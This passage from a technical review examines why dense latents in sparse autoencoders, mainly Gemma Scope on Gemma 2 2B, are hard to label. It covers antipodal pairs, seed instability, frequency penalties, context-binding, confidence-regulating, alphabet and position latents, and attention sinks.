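Denser latents tended to have higher scores, and most that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The trend held for JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope at layers 16 and 25, and for TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, a workshop paper, also describes pairs that together reconstruct specific directions in the residual stream. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, another workshop paper, reports that the two latents in a pair never fire on the same token. This fits the explanation above, since a quantity can't be positive and negative at once.

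Pairs help explain the high densities. If a quantity is present on every token and is positive as often as it is negative, each latent in the pair can fire on nearly half of all tokens. The line along which the quantity varies comes from the model, but it is split into two latents because latent activations can't be negative.

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* proposes an SAE without this rule, in which one latent can represent both "pressure too high" and "pressure too low". In such an SAE, a pair of latents that fire on 30% and 35% of tokens could become one latent that fires on 65%. The number of dense latents would fall and their density would rise, even though the model had not changed.

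Pairs also cause a problem for labelling, because the usual procedure doesn't show the labelling model the texts on which a latent's partner fires most strongly. The contrast between the two sets of texts might be easier to describe than either set alone.

### The subspace recurs, but the latents change

*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that the subspace of the dense latents stays much the same when SAEs are trained with different seeds, the numbers that determine their random starting values, but the individual latents differ. If each dense latent matched a single concept in the model, SAEs trained with different seeds should find the same latents.

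A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the model uses two perpendicular directions for two signals, and that a token has the value 3 on one and 1 on the other, or (3, 1). An SAE whose latents point along (1, 0) and (0, 1) represents the token with the values 3 and 1. Another SAE has latents that point along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and it represents the same token with the values 2.83 and 1.41:

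$$2.83 \times (0.71,\ 0.71) + 1.41 \times (0.71,\ -0.71) \approx (3,\ 1)$$

Both SAEs reconstruct the token, and both use two latents. An L0 penalty gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

For rare signals, training favours latents that line up with the model's own directions, because when only one signal is present, as in (3, 0), the first SAE needs one latent and the second needs two. If signals are almost always present together, few tokens contain only one of them. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their dense latents may span the right subspace without matching the true directions inside it.

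Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a similar pattern among much rarer latents. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 that differed only in their seed. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if the decoder direction of any latent there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but some latents reappeared in 5% or fewer. Together, though, these unstable latents covered a subspace that recurred across seeds.

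Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data whose true directions they knew. When those directions lay in a low-dimensional subspace, the SAEs recovered the subspace but not the directions. This experiment supports the general explanation but did not test it on dense latents. In GPT-2, the unstable latents contributed little to the reconstruction and fired on an average of only 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones.

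If the individual dense latents change with the seed, labelling them one by one has limited value. An accurate label can describe when a certain latent in Gemma Scope fires, but that latent may be a mixture of several signals that exists only in that SAE, in which case the label wouldn't carry over to another SAE of the same layer. Failing to find a label also doesn't mean that the subspace is meaningless, because it may contain a few simple signals along directions that don't match any single latent. Researchers who want to explain the subspace may do better to look for those directions than to label the latents.

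The choice of L0 can also cause mixing. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data with 50 known features, each active on 5% to 34.5% of samples. Most of these features count as dense under the 10% threshold. An average of 11 features were active at once, and an SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50 features exactly, so an SAE can in principle learn dense features correctly.

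With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several correlated features, and the latents for the most frequent features were affected most. Training favored this mixing because it lowered the error. The SAE with mixed latents had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE given the true features and the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in common use have an L0 that is too low. If this applies to Gemma Scope, some of its dense latents could come from real dense signals and still be unreadable because training mixed those signals with others.

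Rajamanoharan and colleagues found a seemingly conflicting result in Gemma 2 9B, where dense JumpReLU latents became easier to interpret as L0 went down. The two findings may be compatible, since a latent can fire on text that is easy to describe and still point in a slightly wrong direction. But nobody has shown that the dense latents in Gemma Scope are unreadable because its L0 is too low.

Sun and colleagues also suspect that some dense latents are noisy combinations of several rare signals and don't represent a dense signal. They have no method for identifying these latents.

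### Training SAEs with no dense latents

Smith and colleagues tested the quadratic-frequency penalty in their March 2025 experiment on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They set $\omega_0$ to 0.1 or 0.01 and compared the resulting SAEs with standard JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs.

The penalty largely eliminated dense latents. At the same L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU penalty but compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs. The rest of the frequency distribution kept its shape, especially with $\omega_0 = 0.1$. So at this layer, an SAE can reconstruct the activations almost as well without dense latents.

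Labels for SAEs with the new penalty also tended to score better than those for standard JumpReLU SAEs when Smith and colleagues weighted each latent by how often it fired, but Gated SAEs scored best at low L0. At high L0, scores rose with L0 for SAEs with the new penalty but fell for the other types, and the team had no good explanation for this.

For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind used a modified version of the method. Its main penalty pulls the number of active latents on each token towards a target. This penalty would not prevent dense latents by itself and, if anything, slightly favours them. In the example with 1,000 latents, suppose that the target is 20 and that the latents fire independently. The average penalty is then 1.96λ for the even arrangement and 1.49λ for the one with 20 dense latents, because the number of active latents varies less from token to token in the second case.

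Google DeepMind eliminated all latents with firing frequencies above 10% by using an aggressive setting of the second penalty, which targets high frequencies. The team measured the frequencies in residual-stream SAEs from models of different sizes, using 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens and excluding special tokens. Latents that fired more often were still slightly less interpretable than rarer ones. Google DeepMind did not publish a comparison with otherwise identical SAEs trained without the second penalty, so it is unknown how much the penalty worsened reconstruction in this suite.

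These results weaken the claim that the model makes dense latents unavoidable. They don't contradict the removal experiment by Sun and colleagues, who deleted the dense directions from the activations. Google DeepMind left the activations as they were and changed only how heavily training penalized latents that fire often. Whatever dense signals Gemma 3 has are still there, and the SAE has to represent them with latents that fire less often or leave part of them in its error.

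### Are the dense latents gone or only split?

Smith and colleagues raised an objection to their own method. The penalty might divide one unreadable dense latent into several rarer latents that are just as unreadable. Suppose that ten latents, each firing on 5% of tokens, replace one latent that fires on 50%. With $\omega_0 = 0.1$, the penalty for the single latent is

$$0.50 \times (1 + 5) = 3.0$$

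times λ, and the penalty for the ten together is

$$10 \times 0.05 \times (1 + 0.5) = 0.75$$

times λ. The split cuts the penalty by three quarters and leaves no latent above 10%, even if none of the ten has a usable label. Smith and colleagues add that the same thing could be happening in Gated SAEs. If so, the lower number of dense latents in those SAEs would not mean that they represent dense signals any better.

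A commenter on the March 2025 update argued that if dense latents are directions in a subspace that the model uses on most tokens, splitting them would move the SAE away from the model's representation, even if interpretability scores improved. One member of the team replied that something like this was "pretty plausible". The team had published the penalty as an idea for others to try, without claiming that it was better, and would probably have checked it further if it had kept working on SAEs.

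The commenter also objected that penalising the spread of frequencies had no theoretical justification. Another team member answered that a training method without one can be acceptable as long as the evaluation measures what people care about. The commenter agreed but doubted that automated interpretability scores do. Sun and colleagues side with the commenter on the main point. They regard their results as a challenge to such penalties and suggest designing SAEs that reserve part of their capacity for dense subspaces.

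The frequency distribution in the March 2025 experiment hardly changed below the dense range. This is only weak, indirect evidence against splitting, because the new latents could be too few to see easily in a chart. In the SAEs that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained, for example, splitting each of the 78 or fewer dense latents into ten would produce at most 780 latents, or 0.6% of the dictionary.

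The frequency-weighted scores are more informative. One latent that fires on 50% of tokens has the same weight as ten that fire on 5% each, so splitting it into equally unreadable parts would leave the average unchanged. The scores tended to improve, which suggests that the penalty did more than split dense latents in this way. But better scores don't show that the new latents match the model's concepts, because a latent that covers a narrower range of text may be easier to label even when the division between it and its neighbours is arbitrary.

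No published study appears to have tested directly for splitting in either the March 2025 SAEs or Gemma Scope 2. A test would need two SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 3, one trained with the frequency penalty and one without. Researchers could then check whether groups of rarer latents in the first SAE point in nearly the same direction as a dense latent in the second, and whether together they cover the same tokens that the dense latent fires on.

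## What do dense latents represent?

Dense latents in Gemma Scope have several unrelated functions, such as tracking the current subject of a text and adjusting the model's confidence in its next-token prediction. Sun and colleagues identified these functions with automated tests on the 16K-wide residual-stream SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B, but they explained fewer than half of the dense latents. One group of latents tracks a token's position in its sentence, paragraph or text. The table shows the other five groups.

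| Class | What its latents seem to do | Where they are dense |
|---|---|---|
| Context-binding | Fire on one of the current subjects of a text | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Use directions that barely affect which token comes next; some adjust confidence | Last layers |
| Alphabet | Promote or suppress tokens with the same first letter | Final layer |
| Meaningful-word | Fire on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Early layers |
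| First principal component | Reconstruct the direction along which activations vary most | Across the model |

### Latents whose subject changes with the text

Some dense latents in the middle layers fire on long, unbroken stretches of text. Their high firing rate alone doesn't explain this, since a latent that fired on 30% of tokens at random would have an average run of only 1/(1 − 0.30) ≈ 1.4 tokens.

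Sun and colleagues call some dense latents context-binding. Such a latent seems to have a specific subject within one text, but a different subject in the next. For example, latents 7541 and 2009 at layer 12 are an antipodal pair. In one text, 7541 fires on facts about a casino and 2009 on the search for a buyer. In another, 7541 fires on healthcare and 2009 on a press conference. Sun and colleagues suggest that the directions of these latents work like a register, a storage slot that holds whichever subject is active.

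To test whether these directions affect what the model writes, Sun and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B on texts of at least 400 tokens. In each text, they collected the passages where either latent of a pair fired for at least five tokens in a row. The model then continued the text three times, once without steering, once steered towards the first latent and once towards the second. To steer, they removed the part of the activation along the pair's directions, then added the chosen latent's direction at twice its earlier strength in that text.

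Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each continuation was more like the first latent's passages or the second's, or whether this was unclear. A flip occurs when steering changes the judgement, and it is correct if the new judgement matches the latent the model was steered towards. Suppose the unsteered continuation resembles the casino passages, and the steered one is about finding a buyer. The flip is correct if the model was steered towards 2009 and incorrect if it was steered towards 7541.

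Sun and colleagues classified a pair as context-binding if more than 75% of its flips were correct. Latents 15275 and 11449 at layer 13 reached 81.5%, and latents 14906 and 14599 at layer 12 reached 76.5%. If steering only disturbed the text, about half of the flips would be correct. The published comparison includes only pairs with at least 40 flips. If 40 flips were random, 30 or more would be correct only about 0.1% of the time, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the best pairs.

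The judge could match continuations to passages from the same text, but usually not to passages from other texts. For the eleven highest-scoring pairs, it answered "unclear" in 2 to 5% of cases when the passages came from the same text and in 53 to 80% when they came from other texts. For the pair 7541 and 2009, the rates were 4% and 71%.

Labels become vague in the same way. Sun and colleagues repeatedly gave Gemini five examples of latent 7541 firing and asked for a label. When all five came from one text, the labels included "References to the Beautiful Creatures book series" and "Mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet or their music", which don't fit other texts. When the examples came from different texts, the labels were broad enough to fit almost any text, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts" and "Referring to a specific concept or phenomenon by its name or a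 descriptive phrase". The usual procedure draws its examples from many texts, so it tends to produce these broad labels.

These results don't prove that the meaning of the direction changes. A continuation resembles earlier passages from the same text, which would lower the "unclear" rate for any latent. A latent with one abstract meaning, such as background information rather than current events, would also pick out a different subject in each text, and steering towards it would then bring up that subject, as in the experiment. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a general property that is hard to describe. The flips do show that these directions influence what the model writes about, an effect that a label based on activating passages would miss.

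Later work supports the idea that models carry some information over long stretches of text. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) found that SAE latents in several language models stay active for longer in deeper layers. Removing the persistent latents made activations at distant points in a text less similar. Cagnetta and Acevedo measured how long a latent stays active, but not whether it represents the same thing in every text.

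### Latents that adjust the model's confidence

Nullspace latents involve the last step of the model's computation. The model first normalises the final residual-stream vector $x$ by dividing it by its root mean square (RMS), a measure of its size. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)}$$

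The logits are scores, one per token, which the model converts into probabilities. Some directions in $x$ have a strong effect on the logits and others have almost none. A standard method, singular value decomposition, ranks the directions by this effect. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that the effect drops to nearly zero at around the 755th of GPT-2 Small's 768 directions. The weakest directions form the effective null space of the matrix.

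A signal in these directions can still change the output through the normalisation. For example, a vector might have two numbers, of which only the first affects the logits. Token A's logit is twice the normalised first number, and token B's is always zero. For $x = (2, 0)$, the RMS is 1.41, A's logit is 2.83 and A's probability is 94%. For $x = (2, 4)$, the RMS rises to 3.16, A's logit falls to 1.26 and its probability falls to 78%. A is still the most likely token, but the model is less confident, and the entropy of its output, which measures how widely the probability is spread, rises from 0.31 to 0.76 bits.

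Researchers can test for this mechanism by freezing the normalisation. In the example, the model would keep dividing by 1.41, so the second number would have no effect and A would stay at 94%. Stolfo and colleagues tested individual neurons in GPT-2 Small this way. Freezing the normalisation removed much of the effect on the model's loss for six neurons that write almost entirely to the weak directions, but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. When a text repeats itself, these six "entropy neurons" make the model less confident that the repetition will continue, which limits the loss if it doesn't.

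Sun and colleagues looked for latents that read from the same kind of directions at layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They counted a latent as nullspace-aligned if more than 0.2 of its encoder direction's length lay in the ten weakest directions. About 65 of the 16,384 latents (0.4%) met this threshold. Three quarters of these were dense, accounting for 40% of all dense latents in that SAE.

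The cutoff of 0.2 is fairly low, since a latent at that value has only 4% (0.2²) of its squared length in the weak directions. But it is well above chance, because a random direction in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional space would score about 0.07.

Sun and colleagues used a stricter cutoff of 0.3 for the entropy test. They removed the information along each latent's direction and measured the change in the output's entropy, with 50 random latents for comparison. Some nullspace latents changed the entropy much more than the random ones, and latent 14325 had by far the largest effect. Removing 14325 and its opposite, 13748, lowered the entropy. The change was much smaller with the normalisation frozen, as the mechanism predicts. The pair's activity also correlated strongly with the output's entropy.

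It would therefore be easy to label the pair as adjusting the model's confidence, but a labelling model would probably not find this label. The texts on which nullspace latents fire have no clear pattern, because a model can be uncertain about any subject. The tokens they promote are mostly rare ones that the model hardly learned during training, so Lin's newer labelling method, which supplies promoted tokens, would have the same problem. To find such a label, a method would have to measure the latent's effect on the whole output distribution.

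Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy, so their function is still unknown. Sun and colleagues suggest that some may be related to attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) had linked attention sinks to the same weak directions.

### First letters and parts of speech

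Alphabet latents are the easiest dense latents to label if the labelling model gets information about the output. Sun and colleagues multiplied each latent's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix and listed the 100 tokens it promoted most and the 100 it suppressed most. A latent counted as an alphabet latent if at least 90 of the tokens in either list began with the same character. At layer 25, 114 latents met this criterion, and 21 of them were dense.

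Latent 15287, which corresponds to R, fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of its top 100 tokens begin with R. Latent 357 tends to fire on tokens that begin with "br" and is active on only 0.6% of tokens. Sun and colleagues attribute such differences to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides a broad pattern among several more specific latents.

The pattern is hard to see in the activating texts because the R begins a possible next token, not the token on which the latent fires. Far fewer than 16% of English words begin with R, so on most of the tokens where 15287 fires, the next word must begin with something else. A labelling model could therefore miss the pattern even if it also got the next tokens. The pattern is obvious in the list of promoted tokens. At the last layer, this list is also good evidence of what the latent does, since only the normalisation and the unembedding matrix come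 after the latent.

Some labelling methods already include this information. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) gives the labelling model the ten most promoted and ten most suppressed tokens, along with five of the strongest contexts and five random ones. This method should work for alphabet latents, but not for nullspace latents.

In the early layers, many dense latents depend on the part of speech of the current token. Sun and colleagues ran the model on 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of English texts with grammatical tags, and checked how well each tag predicted whether a latent fired. Single tags such as "verb" did not predict this well enough, so they combined nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into one category of "meaningful words".

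Their measure was the AUC, the area under the curve that plots true positives against false positives. When both the prediction and the outcome are yes or no, it equals the average of two rates:

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{firings on meaningful words}}{\text{all firings}} + \frac{\text{silent tokens that are other words}}{\text{all silent tokens}}\right)$$

Many dense latents in the early layers had an AUC of about 0.80, above the 0.75 cutoff for the class. A latent has an AUC of 0.80 if, for example, 85% of its firings are on meaningful words and 75% of the tokens where it doesn't fire are other words. At layer 2, for instance, latent 15089 fires on meaningful words, while its opposite, 13092, fires on proper nouns and on function words such as "the" and "in".

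Fuzzing scores use the same formula, so "nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs" would be a usable label for these latents, with a score near 0.80 if the scoring model recognised every part of speech correctly. Paulo and colleagues found a median of 0.73 for 16K-wide SAEs in Gemma 2 9B.

A labelling model can easily miss this category because every passage contains meaningful words, whatever else the passages share. Detection tests also work poorly here, since they need passages in which the latent never fires. If a latent fired on 30% of tokens at random, it would fail to fire in only about one in 90,000 passages of 32 tokens. Fuzzing avoids this problem because it tests individual tokens.

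Sun and colleagues created the combined category after the single tags fell short, and tested it on the same sentences, so a check on other text would be useful. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) provides only indirect evidence. It selected groups of latents for individual parts of speech. For most parts of speech, at least 1 to 4% of the selected latents fired on every token with that tag in the test set. A latent that fires on every noun in ordinary English would be dense, but the study did not look specifically at dense latents.

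### The direction of largest variation

The first principal component of a set of activations is the direction along which they vary most. An SAE can greatly reduce its squared error by representing this direction, so dense latents might simply represent the largest principal components. The earlier workshop paper *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* reported that dense latents align with principal directions of variance.

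In the full study, Sun and colleagues report that just one antipodal pair reconstructs most of the first component, with a cosine similarity above 0.75. The other dense latents have only a small part of their length in that component, or even in the first five components. At layer 12, SAEs with a different L0 or width still had latents for the first component, but not many more of them.

This pair has a precise geometric description but no usable label, because the texts on which it fires have no obvious pattern. Knowing that a latent lies along the direction of largest variation doesn't help a reader predict when it fires. A principal component can also combine several signals, and then no single description of the texts would be accurate.

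Deng, Jin and colleagues found in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* that a somewhat larger subspace accounts for most dense latents at this layer. They trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with a small extra component that could represent 24 directions, with no limit on how often it was active. This reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. The 24 directions were close to the top 24 principal components, but removing them from the model increased its prediction loss 7.5-fold, while removing the principal components increased it 2.8-fold.

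These directions also contain information about the topic of a text. A classifier identified the topic of exam questions from the model's activations with 98.7% accuracy, but did no better than chance after Deng and colleagues removed the 24 directions. Removing 2,048 ordinary latents related to topics made almost no difference.

This result suggests another explanation for context-binding latents, some of which are at the same layer. If a classifier can recognise topics across many texts, the topics must have fairly stable places in the 24-dimensional space. A latent covers only one line through that space. Two subjects in a text would usually lie at different points along the line, so one latent of the pair would fire on the first subject and the other on the second. In the next text, the same line would separate two other subjects, and the pair would appear to change meaning even though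 the topics had not moved. Nobody appears to have tested this. If it is right, researchers should be able to use a map of the topics to predict which latent will fire on which subject in a new text.

### How the classes change from early to late layers

In the early layers, most of the dense latents that Sun and colleagues could classify depend on the current token or its position. Context-binding latents become prominent in the middle layers. Nullspace and alphabet latents appear towards the end, where the model has to turn its internal state into a prediction, though the alphabet latents are dense only in the final layer. The total number of dense latents rises in the last two layers.

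So no single change to the labelling procedure would be enough. The procedure would need to test meaningful-word latents against grammatical categories, show several passages from the same text for context-binding latents, list the promoted tokens for alphabet latents, and experiment on the model's output for latents that regulate confidence.

### How many dense latents remain unexplained?

Sun and colleagues say only that they can explain less than half of the dense latents. At layer 25, the alphabet class contains 20% of the dense latents and the nullspace class 40%. Together, the two classes cover up to 60% of that layer's dense latents, so the explained share must be lower in at least some other layers.

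This work could give usable labels to a smaller share of dense latents than it classifies, because some classes describe a latent's direction but not its function. The 21 dense alphabet latents have a clear function, but only some of the 40 to 50 dense nullspace latents affect entropy. The rest are classified only by their direction, as is the pair for the first principal component.

The size of each class also depends on cutoffs that Sun and colleagues chose as reasonable values for an overview. They assigned latents that passed two tests to the class whose test they trusted more. Most of the analysis covers a single model, with one SAE width and one L0 per layer. In the early layers, the number of latents just above 10% density probably fluctuates by chance, and most of those latents are related to parts of speech. Some meaningful-word latents may therefore count as dense in one SAE and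 not in another.

Some of the unexplained dense latents may be noisy sums of rarer concepts, as Sun and colleagues suspect, and have no meaning of their own. Others may belong to classes that the tests did not cover. The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* mentions dense latents that fire on numeric data, for which the later study has no class. It also reports that dense latents are unusually similar to the SAE's decoder bias, the constant vector that the decoder adds on every token. A latent along that vector may mainly adjust the constant up or down.

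Stolfo and colleagues describe neurons in the last layer of the small model Pythia 410M that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is. This moves the prediction towards or away from the overall token frequencies. A dense latent could do the same, but none of the six tests, including the one for position, covers this.

*What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (2026) describes "anything-but-X" latents in a model of chemical formulas. These latents fire on every token except certain ones. One of them is silent on common tokens for carbon and active on most others. A labelling model given only examples of firing would miss this pattern, because it depends on the tokens where the latent is silent. The function of these latents is unclear, and they may exist only because the SAE was small.

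### Evidence from other models

The closest comparison is "Interpretable dense features", a note by Brian Chen and Joshua Batson in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). They looked at the ten densest latents in a dictionary of 30 million for one of Anthropic's Claude models and offered plausible interpretations for six. The dictionary was a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts the outputs of MLPs in several layers.

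Many of the ten latents relate to grammar or to how the text is divided into tokens. The densest one fires on content words (roughly, "meaningful words"). Others respond to newlines, commas and places where a sentence could end. Chen and Batson had expected a dictionary of this size to split such broad latents into narrower ones. Because it did not, they suspect that all ten have some interpretable role, including the four they could not explain.

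This is weak evidence about Gemma Scope. Ten latents are a small sample, the interpretations have no scores, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the notes like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting. Chen and Batson also found no antipodal pairs, and apart from the content-word latent, they saw no clear match with the dense latents in the workshop paper by Sun's group. They note that a transcoder solves a different problem, so its latents need not have the same geometry. Still, latents for content words appeared in a different model and with a different method, so they are less likely to be an accident of one SAE.

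Nobody appears to have repeated the full classification on Llama Scope or Gemma Scope 2. There is some reason to expect nullspace latents in Llama Scope, since Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in the older LLaMA2 7B. The alphabet test and the nullspace cutoff would take little compute, because they need only the weights of the SAE and the model. In Gemma Scope 2, no latent fires on more than 10% of tokens, so researchers would have to look for the same signals among latents that fire less often.

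## Why are latents for position and the start of a text hard to label?

Some latents fire according to a token's position in the text, but the labelling model gets short passages without their positions. These latents therefore seem to fire on unrelated subjects. Many of them could have a short, accurate label, which a simple correlation with position can find. The first token of a text is a harder case because it is a special marker that both suites left out of SAE training, so a label based on it describes how the SAE behaves outside its training data.

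### Passages without their offsets

Take an imaginary latent that fires on tokens 1 to 40 of every text and nowhere else. The labelling procedure might cut the texts into passages of 32 tokens and pick these five:

| Passage | Marked tokens | Place in the text (not shown to the labelling model) |
|---|---|---|
| "Whisk the eggs with the sugar until pale, then fold in…" | all 32 | 1–32 |
| "…the court upheld the ruling on costs, and the…" | first 8 | 33–64 |
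| "…which is why the bridge had to close for repairs…" | all 32 | 1–32 |
| "…scored twice before half-time, but the visitors…" | first 8 | 33–64 |
| "Dear Ms Okafor, thank you for your letter of 3 March…" | all 32 | 1–32 |

Baking, a court ruling, a bridge, a football match and a letter have no subject in common, so the labelling model will probably write something vague. The greeting in the letter suggests the beginning of a text, but the bridge passage starts mid-sentence. Passages often do, because labelling procedures cut long documents into stretches and treat each stretch as a text.

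A correct label would also fail the usual tests. Anyone with the whole text could use the label "the first 40 tokens of a text" to predict this latent perfectly. But the scoring model gets passages without offsets too, so it can't distinguish token 1 from token 600, and the label would score close to 0.5, as a random label would. Adding the offset to each passage would solve both problems.

Latents for sentence position are less affected, because a passage of 32 tokens often contains a full stop. Paragraph breaks are rarer. If paragraphs average 150 tokens, about one passage in five contains a break.

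How often a latent appears to fire also depends on the length of the sample texts. Neuronpedia uses prompts of 128 tokens for its Gemma Scope pages, although it lists a context size of 1,024 tokens for the SAEs. The imaginary latent would fire on 31% of the tokens in these prompts and count as dense, but it would fire on only 3.9% of the tokens in texts of 1,024 tokens. A latent that fires only after token 200 would look dead in Neuronpedia's sample.

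### Finding position latents in Gemma Scope

Sun and colleagues found position latents without using a labelling model. They ran Gemma 2 2B on 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens, or about 5.1 million tokens. For each dense latent, they projected every token's residual-stream vector onto the latent's decoder direction. They compared this projection with the token's distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph and text, using the last full stop, the last newline and the start of the input as proxies.

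Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces the values with their ranks and therefore detects any steady rise or fall. With $n$ tokens, no ties, and a difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of token $i$, it is:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For example, five tokens at distances 1 to 5 might have the projections 4.1, 3.0, 3.3, 1.2 and 0.5. The projections have the ranks 5, 3, 4, 2 and 1, so the differences are −4, −1, −1, 2 and 4, and their squares add up to 38:

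$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 38}{5 \times 24} = -0.9$$

The projection falls almost steadily with distance. Sun and colleagues classified a latent as a position latent if $|\rho|$ was above 0.4 for at least one of the three distances. At that cutoff, position accounts for only 16% (0.4²) of the variation in the ranks, so "distance from the start" would be a rough label for a latent just above it.

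Sun and colleagues used projections instead of firings because they expected the direction to carry positional information even when the latent's value is below its threshold. This choice makes a large difference. If a latent fires on the first fraction $p$ of a context and is silent on the rest, the rank correlation between firing and position is $-\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$. For the imaginary latent, $p$ is 40/1,024 and the correlation is −0.34, so it would miss the cutoff even though position alone determines when it fires.

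A projection that declines over the whole context would easily pass the correlation test, but one that peaks in the middle would have a correlation near zero, because the rise and the fall cancel out. The test can therefore miss latents for a narrow range of positions. It also covered only dense latents, and Sun and colleagues took the densities from Neuronpedia. With prompts of 128 tokens, latents for the start of a text are more likely to count as dense, and latents for positions beyond that length can't appear.

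Latents that track sentences and paragraphs are prominent before layer 10, while latents that track distance from the start of the text appear throughout the model. At layer 5, the projection for latent 4341 is high at the beginnings of sentences, and latent 697 tracks position in the whole context. Sun and colleagues point out that position is always relevant to prediction. To predict a full stop, for example, a model needs information about how far into the sentence it is.

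Latent 8680, also at layer 5, tracks the beginnings of paragraphs. When Sun and colleagues added formatting newlines to a text, the latent did not respond to them as it does to new paragraphs. They conclude that it tracks real paragraph breaks, for which distance from the last newline is only a proxy. "Tokens after a newline" would therefore be a poor label for text with a line break at the end of every line. They published this check for only one example, so it is unclear how many paragraph latents behave this way.

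Sentence and paragraph latents are also hard to tell apart. Full stops and newlines often occur together, and latents with a high correlation for one tend to have a high correlation for the other. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of these latents combine two separate signals. In that case, neither the label "start of a sentence" nor "start of a paragraph" would be fully accurate.

### Earlier work on GPT-2

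Chughtai and Lau (2024), in *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, had studied a simpler case. GPT-2 Small has a learned vector for each position and adds it to the token's vector before the first layer. Their SAE, with 24,576 latents, reconstructed this sum. They could therefore calculate the value of every latent for every combination of token and position. They gave each latent a position score:

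$$p_i = \max_{\text{pos}}\ \underset{\text{tok}}{\text{mean}}\ f_i(\text{tok}, \text{pos})$$

A latent's positional score is its average value over all tokens at the position where that average is highest. Only about 50 latents, or 0.2%, had a clearly positional score. Each fired on one limited range of positions, regardless of the token, and the first few positions had latents of their own. Almost no latent responded to both position and meaning.

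Latents for position are easy to label if the labelling model is given each token's position, since a label such as "positions 60 to 75" would be accurate. But Chughtai and Lau warn that labelling each latent separately leaves out the geometry. Neighbouring positions have similar vectors, and a list of ranges doesn't describe how the vectors are arranged.

The SAE also failed at positions beyond the 128 it saw in training, where its error was larger than that from guessing a random vector of similar length. Late in a text, a latent for arrows such as "->" fired on "leep". Labels for ordinary concepts can therefore be wrong at positions outside the training range.

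*Dataset sensitivity in feature matching* later found that average latent values in GPT-2 Small rise and fall in waves along the text. Setting the position vectors to zero or shuffling them removed the waves.

These results don't apply directly to the two suites. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 use rotary embeddings, which apply position in the attention calculation and add nothing to the residual stream. Chughtai and Lau note that SAEs for Pythia, which also uses rotary embeddings, don't seem to fail on longer texts. Any positional signal in Gemma 2's residual stream must come from the model's own calculations, so its position latents are better evidence that the model tracks position than the layer 0 latents in GPT-2 are.

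### Attention sinks and the oversized first vector

The input to Gemma and Llama models normally begins with a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. In each attention head, the weights a token gives to itself and earlier tokens add up to 1. According to *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), Xiao and colleagues discovered in 2023 that the first tokens receive much of this weight regardless of their meaning. Tokens like these are called attention sinks.

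One explanation for the attention sink is that a head must distribute its attention weight even when no token is relevant. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites research that treats the sink as an implicit "no-op", an operation that changes nothing, and newer work that disagrees and finds structured, global information in the sink.

The first token's vector also contains a few extremely large numbers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces them to the first token being able to attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear transformation to it in every text, which turns its vector towards a direction that the MLP strongly amplifies. This happened in nearly all the models tested, whichever token came first. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that after this amplification, the vector points in almost the same direction for every input, and attention sinks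 appear in the layers that follow.

Both the BOS token and the first position contribute to attention sinks. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped BOS with the 16th token of each text. In Llama-2 7B, a measure of how strongly attention concentrates on the first position fell only from 0.93 to 0.92, and BOS still acted as a sink at its new position. So if a researcher runs a model without BOS, the first ordinary word probably becomes a sink. The post *Massive activations* adds that, in many models, the unusual values at this position override the token's normal meaning. Latents that fire on that word may then have little to do with the word itself.

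Tokens other than BOS can also have oversized vectors. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues looked for such vectors among 100,000 tokens in several models (*SAEs (Usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, 2024). In the first Gemma 2B, all of them were on BOS tokens. In Mistral-7B, 63% were on BOS, 26% on the first newline and 11% on paragraph symbols. Leaving out BOS may therefore be enough for Gemma but not for every model.

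### What SAEs do on tokens left out of training

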